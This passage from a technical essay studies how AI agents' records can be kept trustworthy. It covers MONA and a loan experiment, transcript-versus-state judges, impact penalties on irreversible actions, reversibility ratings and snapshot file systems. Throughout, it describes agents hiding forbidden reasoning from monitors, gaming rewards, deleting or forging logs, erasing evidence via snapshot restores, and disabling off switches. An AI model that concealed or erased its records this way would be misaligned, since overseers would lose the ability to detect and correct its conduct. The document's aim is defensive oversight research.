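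The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning beat that limit while almost never triggering the monitor. It conveyed the nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more negatively for some applicants. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as high as possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

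The loan experiment shows a risk of rewarding steps and results together. Both models received the same step scores, but under ordinary reinforcement learning these scores led to a process that looked acceptable and still served the forbidden goal.

### What MONA costs

MONA gives up strategies that work for reasons the overseer cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues cite a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts until after the game. MONA would probably not have found it, because nobody would have approved of it in advance. In theory, MONA loses nothing if the overseer predicts the value of every action perfectly, and it does at least as well as an expert if the approval correctly reflects how well that expert would do after each action. Real overseers will often meet neither condition. When Farquhar and colleagues published the method in January 2025, they recommended better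 monitoring instead of MONA for the systems of the time.

Heath tried to replace the perfect approval with something developers could build, using simple models that learned to predict whether an action would lead to intended or unintended behaviour. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The runs were very short, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, and longer training might have made the agent more capable or brought the cheating back.

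MONA also does nothing about cheating that takes a single step. If the reward depends on an error log that is checked right after an action, an agent can empty the log and get the reward in the same step. The size of a step therefore matters, because coding agents can often put several commands in one tool call. An agent could delete its log and submit its work in the same call, and the final reward would then reinforce the deletion too. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps small enough that the agent can't do anything unacceptably dangerous in one.

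### Checking the transcript against the final state

Many developers will still judge the process from a transcript, because watching every step takes a lot of resources. Checking the transcript against the final state can make the judgment harder to fool. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Sauron that runs this check for a list of requirements, such as "the agent consulted the bank account before reporting the total".

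Sauron divides the work between several calls to a language model. An investigator searches the transcript and the final state, retrieving a few relevant passages at a time, and proposes factual claims, citing the source of each. A separate verifier retrieves the cited source and rejects any claim that the source does not support. The investigator then proposes a verdict, and a last check accepts it only if the verified claims are enough to justify it. If the investigator runs out of time or budget, any undecided requirement counts as unmet.

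The researchers tested Sauron on 100 runs by a personal-assistant agent, for which people had judged whether 2,586 requirements were met. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of unmet requirements a system finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Sauron scored 0.97 on requirements about the process and 0.96 on requirements about the outcome. The best existing system, Gandalf, scored 0.90 and 0.93 without reading the transcript. Some actions leave evidence in the final state, and a judge can sometimes guess others from the agent's final message, which may explain why Gandalf scored as high as 0.90 on the process. An agent could exploit a judge that guesses from the final message by claiming work it never did.

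In a second test, the researchers planted faults in recorded runs and paired each faulty version with a clean one. They scored each system by the share of faults it detected minus the share of clean versions it wrongly flagged. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean versions. The systems differed most clearly on faults where the transcript didn't match the final state.

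| System | Evidence it could inspect | State contradicts what the agent reported | Reported change is missing from the state | All 13 kinds of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Transcript and state | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Gandalf, with transcript | Transcript and state | −0.27 | −0.10 | 0.67 |
| Autorubric, with transcript | Transcript | −0.94 | −0.20 | 0.71 |
| Archipelago | Changes in the state | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

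A negative score means the system did worse than it would have by ignoring the evidence and giving every version the same verdict. Autorubric could not inspect the state, so it was unlikely to catch these faults. Gandalf had both sources and still did badly, which suggests that a judge needs to compare the two deliberately.

Two kinds of planted fault resemble erasure. In both, the researchers removed a successful action from the transcript, and in one they left the action's result in the final state. Sauron scored at least 0.90 on both. This was easy because the requirement named the action, and Sauron had to judge whether it had taken place. Sauron also could not tell whether the agent had never performed the action or somebody had removed the entry.

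Grading all 100 runs cost about $298, or $3 a run, which is cheap enough for many evaluators to check every run instead of a sample. But Sauron examines the evidence after the run, so rewarding agents based on its verdicts would give them a reason to alter that evidence. An agent would have to make the transcript and the state agree, which is harder than changing one of them, but a false test result that matches the final files could still pass. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on reliable records and that text written to sway the judge can mislead it. They have not yet used it in training, where agents would have many chances to find its weaknesses.

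### Can rewarding the process teach concealment?

The main objection to process supervision is that an agent under pressure to show a good process may learn to hide a bad one. Sanayei and colleagues cite *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning can learn to hide evidence of reward hacking. *Proof-of-Use* (2025), a paper on research agents, says that step rewards may be harder to game, but also that models can learn to game the monitor.

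In the worked example, suppose a monitor reads the agent's reasoning in every run and fails any run where the agent mentions a shortcut. Honest work is worth 0.60, a shortcut the agent mentions is worth 0, and a shortcut it doesn't mention is worth 0.95. If the agent ever takes a shortcut without mentioning it, training will favour that behaviour. The developers lose the evidence just as they would if the agent had erased it, but no record is missing, so failing runs with gaps in their records does not help.

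The loan experiment shows that a model can get past a monitor, but not that the monitor's penalty caused it to do so. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out of the summary and conveyed it through the tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

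One reply is that developers can observe a record without training on it. If a monitor's findings never affect the reward, training gives the agent no reason to hide anything from it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend monitoring for current systems but warn that using a monitor as a training signal can make bad behaviour harder to detect. They compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics. OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning, which may partly explain why the ExploitGym agents left their plans visible there.

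Observation alone leaves the shortcut worth 0.95 in training, so the agent keeps learning to take it. Developers who adjust the training whenever the monitor finds something, and stop when it finds nothing, also select for agents that the monitor can't catch, though much more slowly. And an agent that plans ahead may hide its reasoning because it expects people to act on what they read, even if training never rewarded hiding it.

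A sensible compromise is to reward or penalise what the agent does, as shown by records it cannot write to, and to monitor its written reasoning without rewarding or penalising it. An agent can easily leave a thought unwritten, but it is much harder to edit a file without leaving a trace in a log of every process on the machine. The agent could still conceal some actions, but developers could use its reasoning to help find them.

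### When process supervision helps

Process supervision protects records best when the agent doesn't write the evidence the judge uses. A judge who scores each step immediately still sees only what the harness passes on, so quick scoring doesn't protect the records if the agent can change the harness.

When a step's score becomes final matters as much as when the step is observed. If reviewers can overturn the score later, an agent that expects this has a reason to erase the record before they review it. Developers who make scores final immediately can no longer correct individual mistakes, but they can still read old records to improve the judge for future runs.

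The overseer must also recognise good steps for the right reasons. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the outcome when a separate, fixed model made the loan decision from the agent's summary. The agent learned to influence that model through the summary's tone, and the cheating returned even under MONA. They expect a similar problem if the overseer relies on a prediction market, because traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. For the same reason, an overseer who approves of whatever will raise the final score would approve of deleting an incriminating log before a review.

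Wrongly failing good steps also weakens the incentive to work honestly, especially on long tasks. Suppose the judge fails a whole run for one bad step and wrongly condemns 1% of good steps. An honest run of 50 steps then has only about a 60% chance of avoiding a wrongful failure, so its value in the worked example falls from 0.60 to 0.36. A shortcut that takes 20 steps is less likely to be failed by mistake. To make honest work the better choice, the judge would have to recognise more than 53% of shortcuts, compared with 37% if it never condemned a good step.

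## Can a penalty on irreversible actions protect records?

A penalty on irreversible actions can discourage an agent from deleting a log that it cannot restore, even if no judge understands why the deletion matters. The penalty does little to protect a log that the agent can rewrite, and some versions of it give the agent a reason to delete its log even after honest work.

Researchers designed such penalties for a broader problem. An agent that pursues only its task may damage things its designers forgot to mention, and nobody can list everything it should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that breaks a vase because the vase stands on its shortest route. They subtract a penalty from the task reward at every step, so the agent receives

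r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. The penalty compares the actual state with a *baseline* state s′, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase, because the detour reduces its reward only slightly, but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette. A strict ban on irreversible actions would prevent it from making the omelette.

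### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the state of the world when the agent began. With this baseline, the agent is also penalized for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a toy sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a certain square, and it can do so just as quickly without touching the dish. But the starting state can't be restored once the customer has eaten, so with two of the three deviation measures the agent took the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. On a company's server, an agent with this baseline might block the scheduled deletion of old logs.

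The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. However, this baseline can encourage *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes its own effects. In another test, a vase on a moving belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the run. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

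The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward. After that, the intact vase is part of the baseline, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to undo the rescue.

Comparing the actual state directly with the baseline would miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent schedules its log for deletion tonight. The log is intact in both states now, and tonight it will be deleted even if the agent does nothing more, so the comparison shows no difference at either time. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two predicted futures, one starting from the actual state and one from the baseline, with the agent inactive in both. The log disappears only in the future that starts from the actual state, so the penalty applies when the agent schedules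 the deletion.

Doing nothing is not always a sensible baseline for measuring the harm an action causes. If an agent driving on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash and ruin the seats, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee on them. Similarly, an agent would get only a small penalty for deleting a log that a failing disk was about to destroy.

### Measuring what the agent can no longer reach

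One way to measure deviation is to check whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. This gives every irreversible action the maximum penalty, so it penalizes breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent that had already sent an email it could not unsend could delete every log on the machine without any further penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability* instead:

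d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

S is the set of all states, |S| is the number of states, and R(x; y) is how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. In the undiscounted version, R is 1 if the agent can certainly reach y eventually and 0 if it never can. The discounted version gives lower values to states that take more steps to reach. The formula adds up how much harder each state has become to reach, ignores any that have become easier, and divides by the number of states.

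*Attainable utility*, a measure by Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with a set of reward functions. It measures how much an action changes the best result the agent could achieve on each function, and its usual form penalises gains as well as losses.

Both measures worked well with the stepwise baseline in the toy environments. For each environment, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that led to the best behaviour, which they could score exactly. Developers of real agents rarely have such a score. The exact calculation also compares all pairs of states, which is impossible for a real computer system.

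### A log in four states

This hypothetical example is not from Krakovna and colleagues. A software fault is either fixed or not, and the agent's log is either present or absent, which makes four states. The agent can fix and reintroduce the fault repeatedly. It can delete the log but cannot restore it.

Suppose the agent has fixed the fault and now deletes the log. If it had done nothing instead, the fault would still be fixed and the log would still exist, so that state is the stepwise baseline.

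| State | Reachable from the baseline | Reachable after deletion | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, log present | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed, log absent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Not fixed, log present | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Not fixed, log absent | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The deletion puts two of the four states out of reach, so d = 2/4 = 0.5. In the earlier example with 30% review, an agent gained 0.275 on average by erasing the record of a shortcut. The penalty outweighs that gain if β × 0.5 is more than 0.275, so β must be above 0.55. Taking the shortcut and keeping the log would still be worth more to the agent than honest work.

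The formula does not distinguish the log from other files. Suppose the machine also holds other files that the agent can delete but not restore. Each deletion halves the number of states the agent can reach, whatever the file contains, so the penalty before weighting is 0.5 for the first deletion, 0.25 for the second and 0.125 for the third. If the agent had already deleted four worthless files as part of its task, the penalty for deleting its log would be only about 0.03. To deter that deletion, β would have to be above 8.8, and at that weight the penalty for deleting the first worthless file would be 4.4, over four times the reward for passing.

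Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps using human feedback. Developers could give extra weight to states in which the log exists, but they would then be listing what the agent must protect, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

If the agent can write the same text back into the log, it can still reach all four states after deleting the log, so the undiscounted penalty for the deletion is 0. If restoring the log takes one step and each step lowers reachability by 1%, the penalty is about 0.005. The penalty therefore protects the log least when the agent has the most control over it. That control also makes the log much weaker evidence, because an agent that can write the original text can also write a different one.

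In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, Naiff and Goel (2023) call relative reachability and attainable utility *indexical* measures because they depend on what the agent itself can still bring about. These measures do not account for what reviewers can find out, so an agent that hides its log but could put it back at any time receives almost no penalty.

The penalty also does not apply to a log entry that was never written. When Claude Mythos Preview kept its forbidden edits out of the version history, it deleted no entry that such a penalty could have counted.

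### When deleting the log lowers the penalty

The inaction baseline can give an agent a reason to delete its log. If the agent had done nothing from the start, the fault would remain and there would be no log, with no work to record. Suppose the penalty is β for each difference from that world. An agent that fixes the fault and keeps its log has caused two differences. If it deletes the log, only one remains, so its penalty falls by β even though it has nothing to hide.

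The log plays the same role here as the vase did in the vase experiment. The agent will not undo the repair, because it would lose its task reward, but it can delete the log without losing any reward. A starting-state baseline has the same fault if the log did not exist when the agent started.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) proposes counting differences in this way, comparing the world with one in which nobody had ever turned the AI on. It suggests using millions or even billions of varied measurements, from the air pressure in Dhaka to closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. It would leave out anything tied too directly to whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use. The same rule would exclude the AI's log if the designers thought to apply it there.

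Armstrong and Levinstein also consider treating an AI as low-impact if nobody can detect that it was ever on. By analogy, they argue that if no record remains to show whether a particular person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. To measure how detectable the AI is, they estimate how much evidence from the future an ideal observer would need before that evidence became more than ten times as likely if the AI had been on as if it had not, or the reverse.

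Suppose each surviving trace of the AI doubles that ratio. The observer then needs four traces, because three give a ratio of only 8 and four give 16. If the future contains eight traces, the observer should need to examine about half of all the evidence. If the AI destroys four of them, the observer has to examine all the remaining evidence, and if it destroys five, even that is not enough. The AI seems to have less impact as it destroys more traces, even though its other effects are unchanged. The proposal treats evidence of an effect as if it were the effect, so it would encourage the AI to destroy evidence, which developers want to prevent.

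Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia article about hypothetical powerful AI systems, describes a similar problem. An AI told to paint all cars pink with as few side effects as possible might obscure people's vision so that they do not notice the new colour, even though whoever gave the order presumably wanted them to notice. The designers cannot solve this by exempting everything that follows from the task, because that would also exempt the effects of a pink paint made of self-replicating machines.

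Developers can write an exemption more easily for logs because they can name the consequence they want to allow, which is reviewers reading the log. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting a chosen output of the AI from the penalty. Exempting the log would remove the reason to delete it but would not add a reason to keep it.

Relative reachability mostly avoids rewarding deletion because it penalises only lost options. An existing log takes no options away from the agent, so keeping it brings no penalty. With the inaction baseline, though, deleting it may bring no penalty either, since the log may be just as hard to reach in the world where the agent did nothing. Penalising only losses also caused a problem when Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that could disable an off switch. Agents penalised only for losses relative to the inaction baseline disabled it, while those penalised for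 changes in either direction did not.

Under the stepwise baseline, the log would have survived if the agent had done nothing at that step, so deleting it adds a difference from the baseline instead of removing one. This makes the stepwise baseline the right starting point for an impact penalty meant to protect records.

### Measuring lost information

A penalty that protects logs should still let an agent tidy up. Naiff and Goel point out that some offsetting is desirable, since a robot that opens a door on its way to buy groceries should also close it. A coding agent should likewise delete its temporary files. Neither baseline distinguishes this cleanup from erasing records. A temporary file and a log are both extra files compared with a world in which the agent did nothing, and deleting either is a loss compared with doing nothing at the latest step. The penalty can distinguish them only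 if it depends on what people could learn from the files.

Designers could measure how much a deletion reduces what reviewers can find out. Suppose 20% of passing runs used a shortcut and an intact log always shows which ones did. A reviewer without the log has an uncertainty of

−0.2 × log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72 bits

where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Destroying the only copy of the log therefore costs 0.72 bits. Deleting a temporary file that reveals nothing about shortcuts costs nothing, and neither does deleting a log when reviewers have another copy. If agents forge their logs so that every run looks honest, the logs no longer distinguish between runs, so forgery costs 0.72 bits too. The designers would have to calculate this over many runs whose true history they know, because a reviewer who reads a single forged log may feel quite certain.

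The penalty's designers would also have to decide in advance which questions about an agent's work matter. A file that is no help in detecting shortcuts might be the only evidence of a privacy breach.

Lawful deletion needs a different baseline. If an agent's job is to delete customers' data after six months, a baseline of doing nothing would leave the data in place, so the agent would be penalized for obeying the law. For the car on the winding road, Krakovna and colleagues suggest a baseline in which the agent follows the road. Here, the agent would follow the company's retention schedule. It would then be penalized for deleting a log early but not for deleting data on time. The researchers warn that such baselines are hard to define without tailoring them to the task.

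Whoever calculates the penalty must also know that the log existed. A list of files and their hashes, kept where the agent cannot change it, would show that the log was missing. But developers who can keep such a list can often keep a copy of the log too. If they do, deleting the original destroys no information, so they hardly need the penalty.

### Rating actions by reversibility

Recent work on AI agents tends to check whether an action is reversible before allowing it, instead of penalising the agent afterwards. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' tool actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each.

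| Class | Can anyone undo the action? | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | The action changes nothing | Act freely |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action can make up for it at a known cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can reverse it or make up for it | Never act without authorisation |

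An action belongs in R1 only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Waghmare and Sufi note that an audit log may meet only the first condition.

Deleting the only copy of a log would count as R4, so an agent that followed the policy would need permission. If the agent can restore the log from its own backup, the deletion could count as R1, and the agent could go ahead without permission. The policy therefore has the same weakness as relative reachability, because an agent that can restore a log may also be able to replace it with an edited version.

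The ratings are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools with AI help. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148, also with AI help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher.

They also applied their system to recordings of 2,158 earlier runs by one model. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their system would have stopped to ask for approval before all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. The whole difference came from treating web browsing as a possible way to leak data. Both would have asked about 1.6 times per harmless run. No one answered these requests, so the replay does not show whether people would have refused the right ones.

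*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores the reversibility of each proposed action from 0 to 1, using rules written by people, and blocks any action that scores below 0.80. If an action can be compensated for but not exactly undone, its score falls according to the type of loss, such as a cancellation fee or an audit-trail entry. If this means the entry that remains after the action is undone, an action that leaves no trace would score better than one that leaves a record, which would be a mild version of the incentive to delete logs.

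Blocking irreversible actions can also interfere with ordinary work. Kang and colleagues tested a blocking system with six models in three areas of customer service, and average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. In the retail tasks, the system often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may legitimately have wanted. For one model on airline tasks, a version that blocked nearly every change raised the score by 0.087, about as much as the full system's 0.080. The benefit may therefore have come from refusing more often. The scores also don't measure how much harm the system prevented.

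### Snapshots can protect records or erase them

A snapshot saves a system's state so it can be restored later. It protects a log if the agent cannot delete the snapshot. But restoring a snapshot can also destroy records. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with a file edited first by an agent and then by a colleague. Restoring the saved version erased the colleague's work in all eight such tests. Similarly, restoring a whole machine to its state an hour ago removes the last hour of log entries along with the mistake the restore was meant to undo. An agent could therefore erase its record with an undo command that looks safe.

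Some designs discard history in normal operation. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that adapts when a user changes the request halfway through a task. It goes back to just before the first action that conflicts with the new request, undoes what it can, and cuts everything after that point from its context. In simulated tasks, this wasted 14.6 times fewer completed steps than starting again, and the results were about as good. Cutting the context is a sensible way to keep an agent from relying on outdated information, but the removed text is also part of the transcript, so the harness should keep a full copy elsewhere.

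YoloFS, the file system in *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, avoids this problem by keeping its history separate from the current files. It records every change in an append-only journal. When an agent returns to an earlier snapshot, YoloFS adds an entry marking the return and keeps the abandoned changes, so a user can still inspect them.

YoloFS also holds back all of an agent's changes, including deletions, until the user accepts them, and the agent cannot accept them itself. In one illustration in the paper, a script's deletion of the system's audit log appears in the list of changes awaiting review. The original log still exists, and the user can reject the deletion. In three of the paper's tests, the agent treated a command's destructive changes as a normal part of the task, but they still needed the user's approval. This protects the log only if the user notices it in the list.

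The extra safety did not create more work for the user. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. Its success rate was 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it.

A full snapshot has to cover more than files. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that undoing only an agent's file edits leaves running programs in a state that no longer matches the files. In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that saves files and running programs together and also records how to reverse changes the agent made to outside services, such as a database. The system added 1–3% to the time agents took on system and database administration tasks.

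With each snapshot, Planarian stores a description of the saved state and of what happened when the agent continued from it. These notes survive when the agent returns to an earlier snapshot, so it can avoid repeating a failed attempt. They could also help reviewers, although a summary is a poor substitute for the full log. Planarian takes its snapshots between tool calls, so they would miss a log entry that the agent wrote and removed within a single call. Sending each entry straight to a separate machine would preserve it, and developers should make sure that agents can't roll that machine back.
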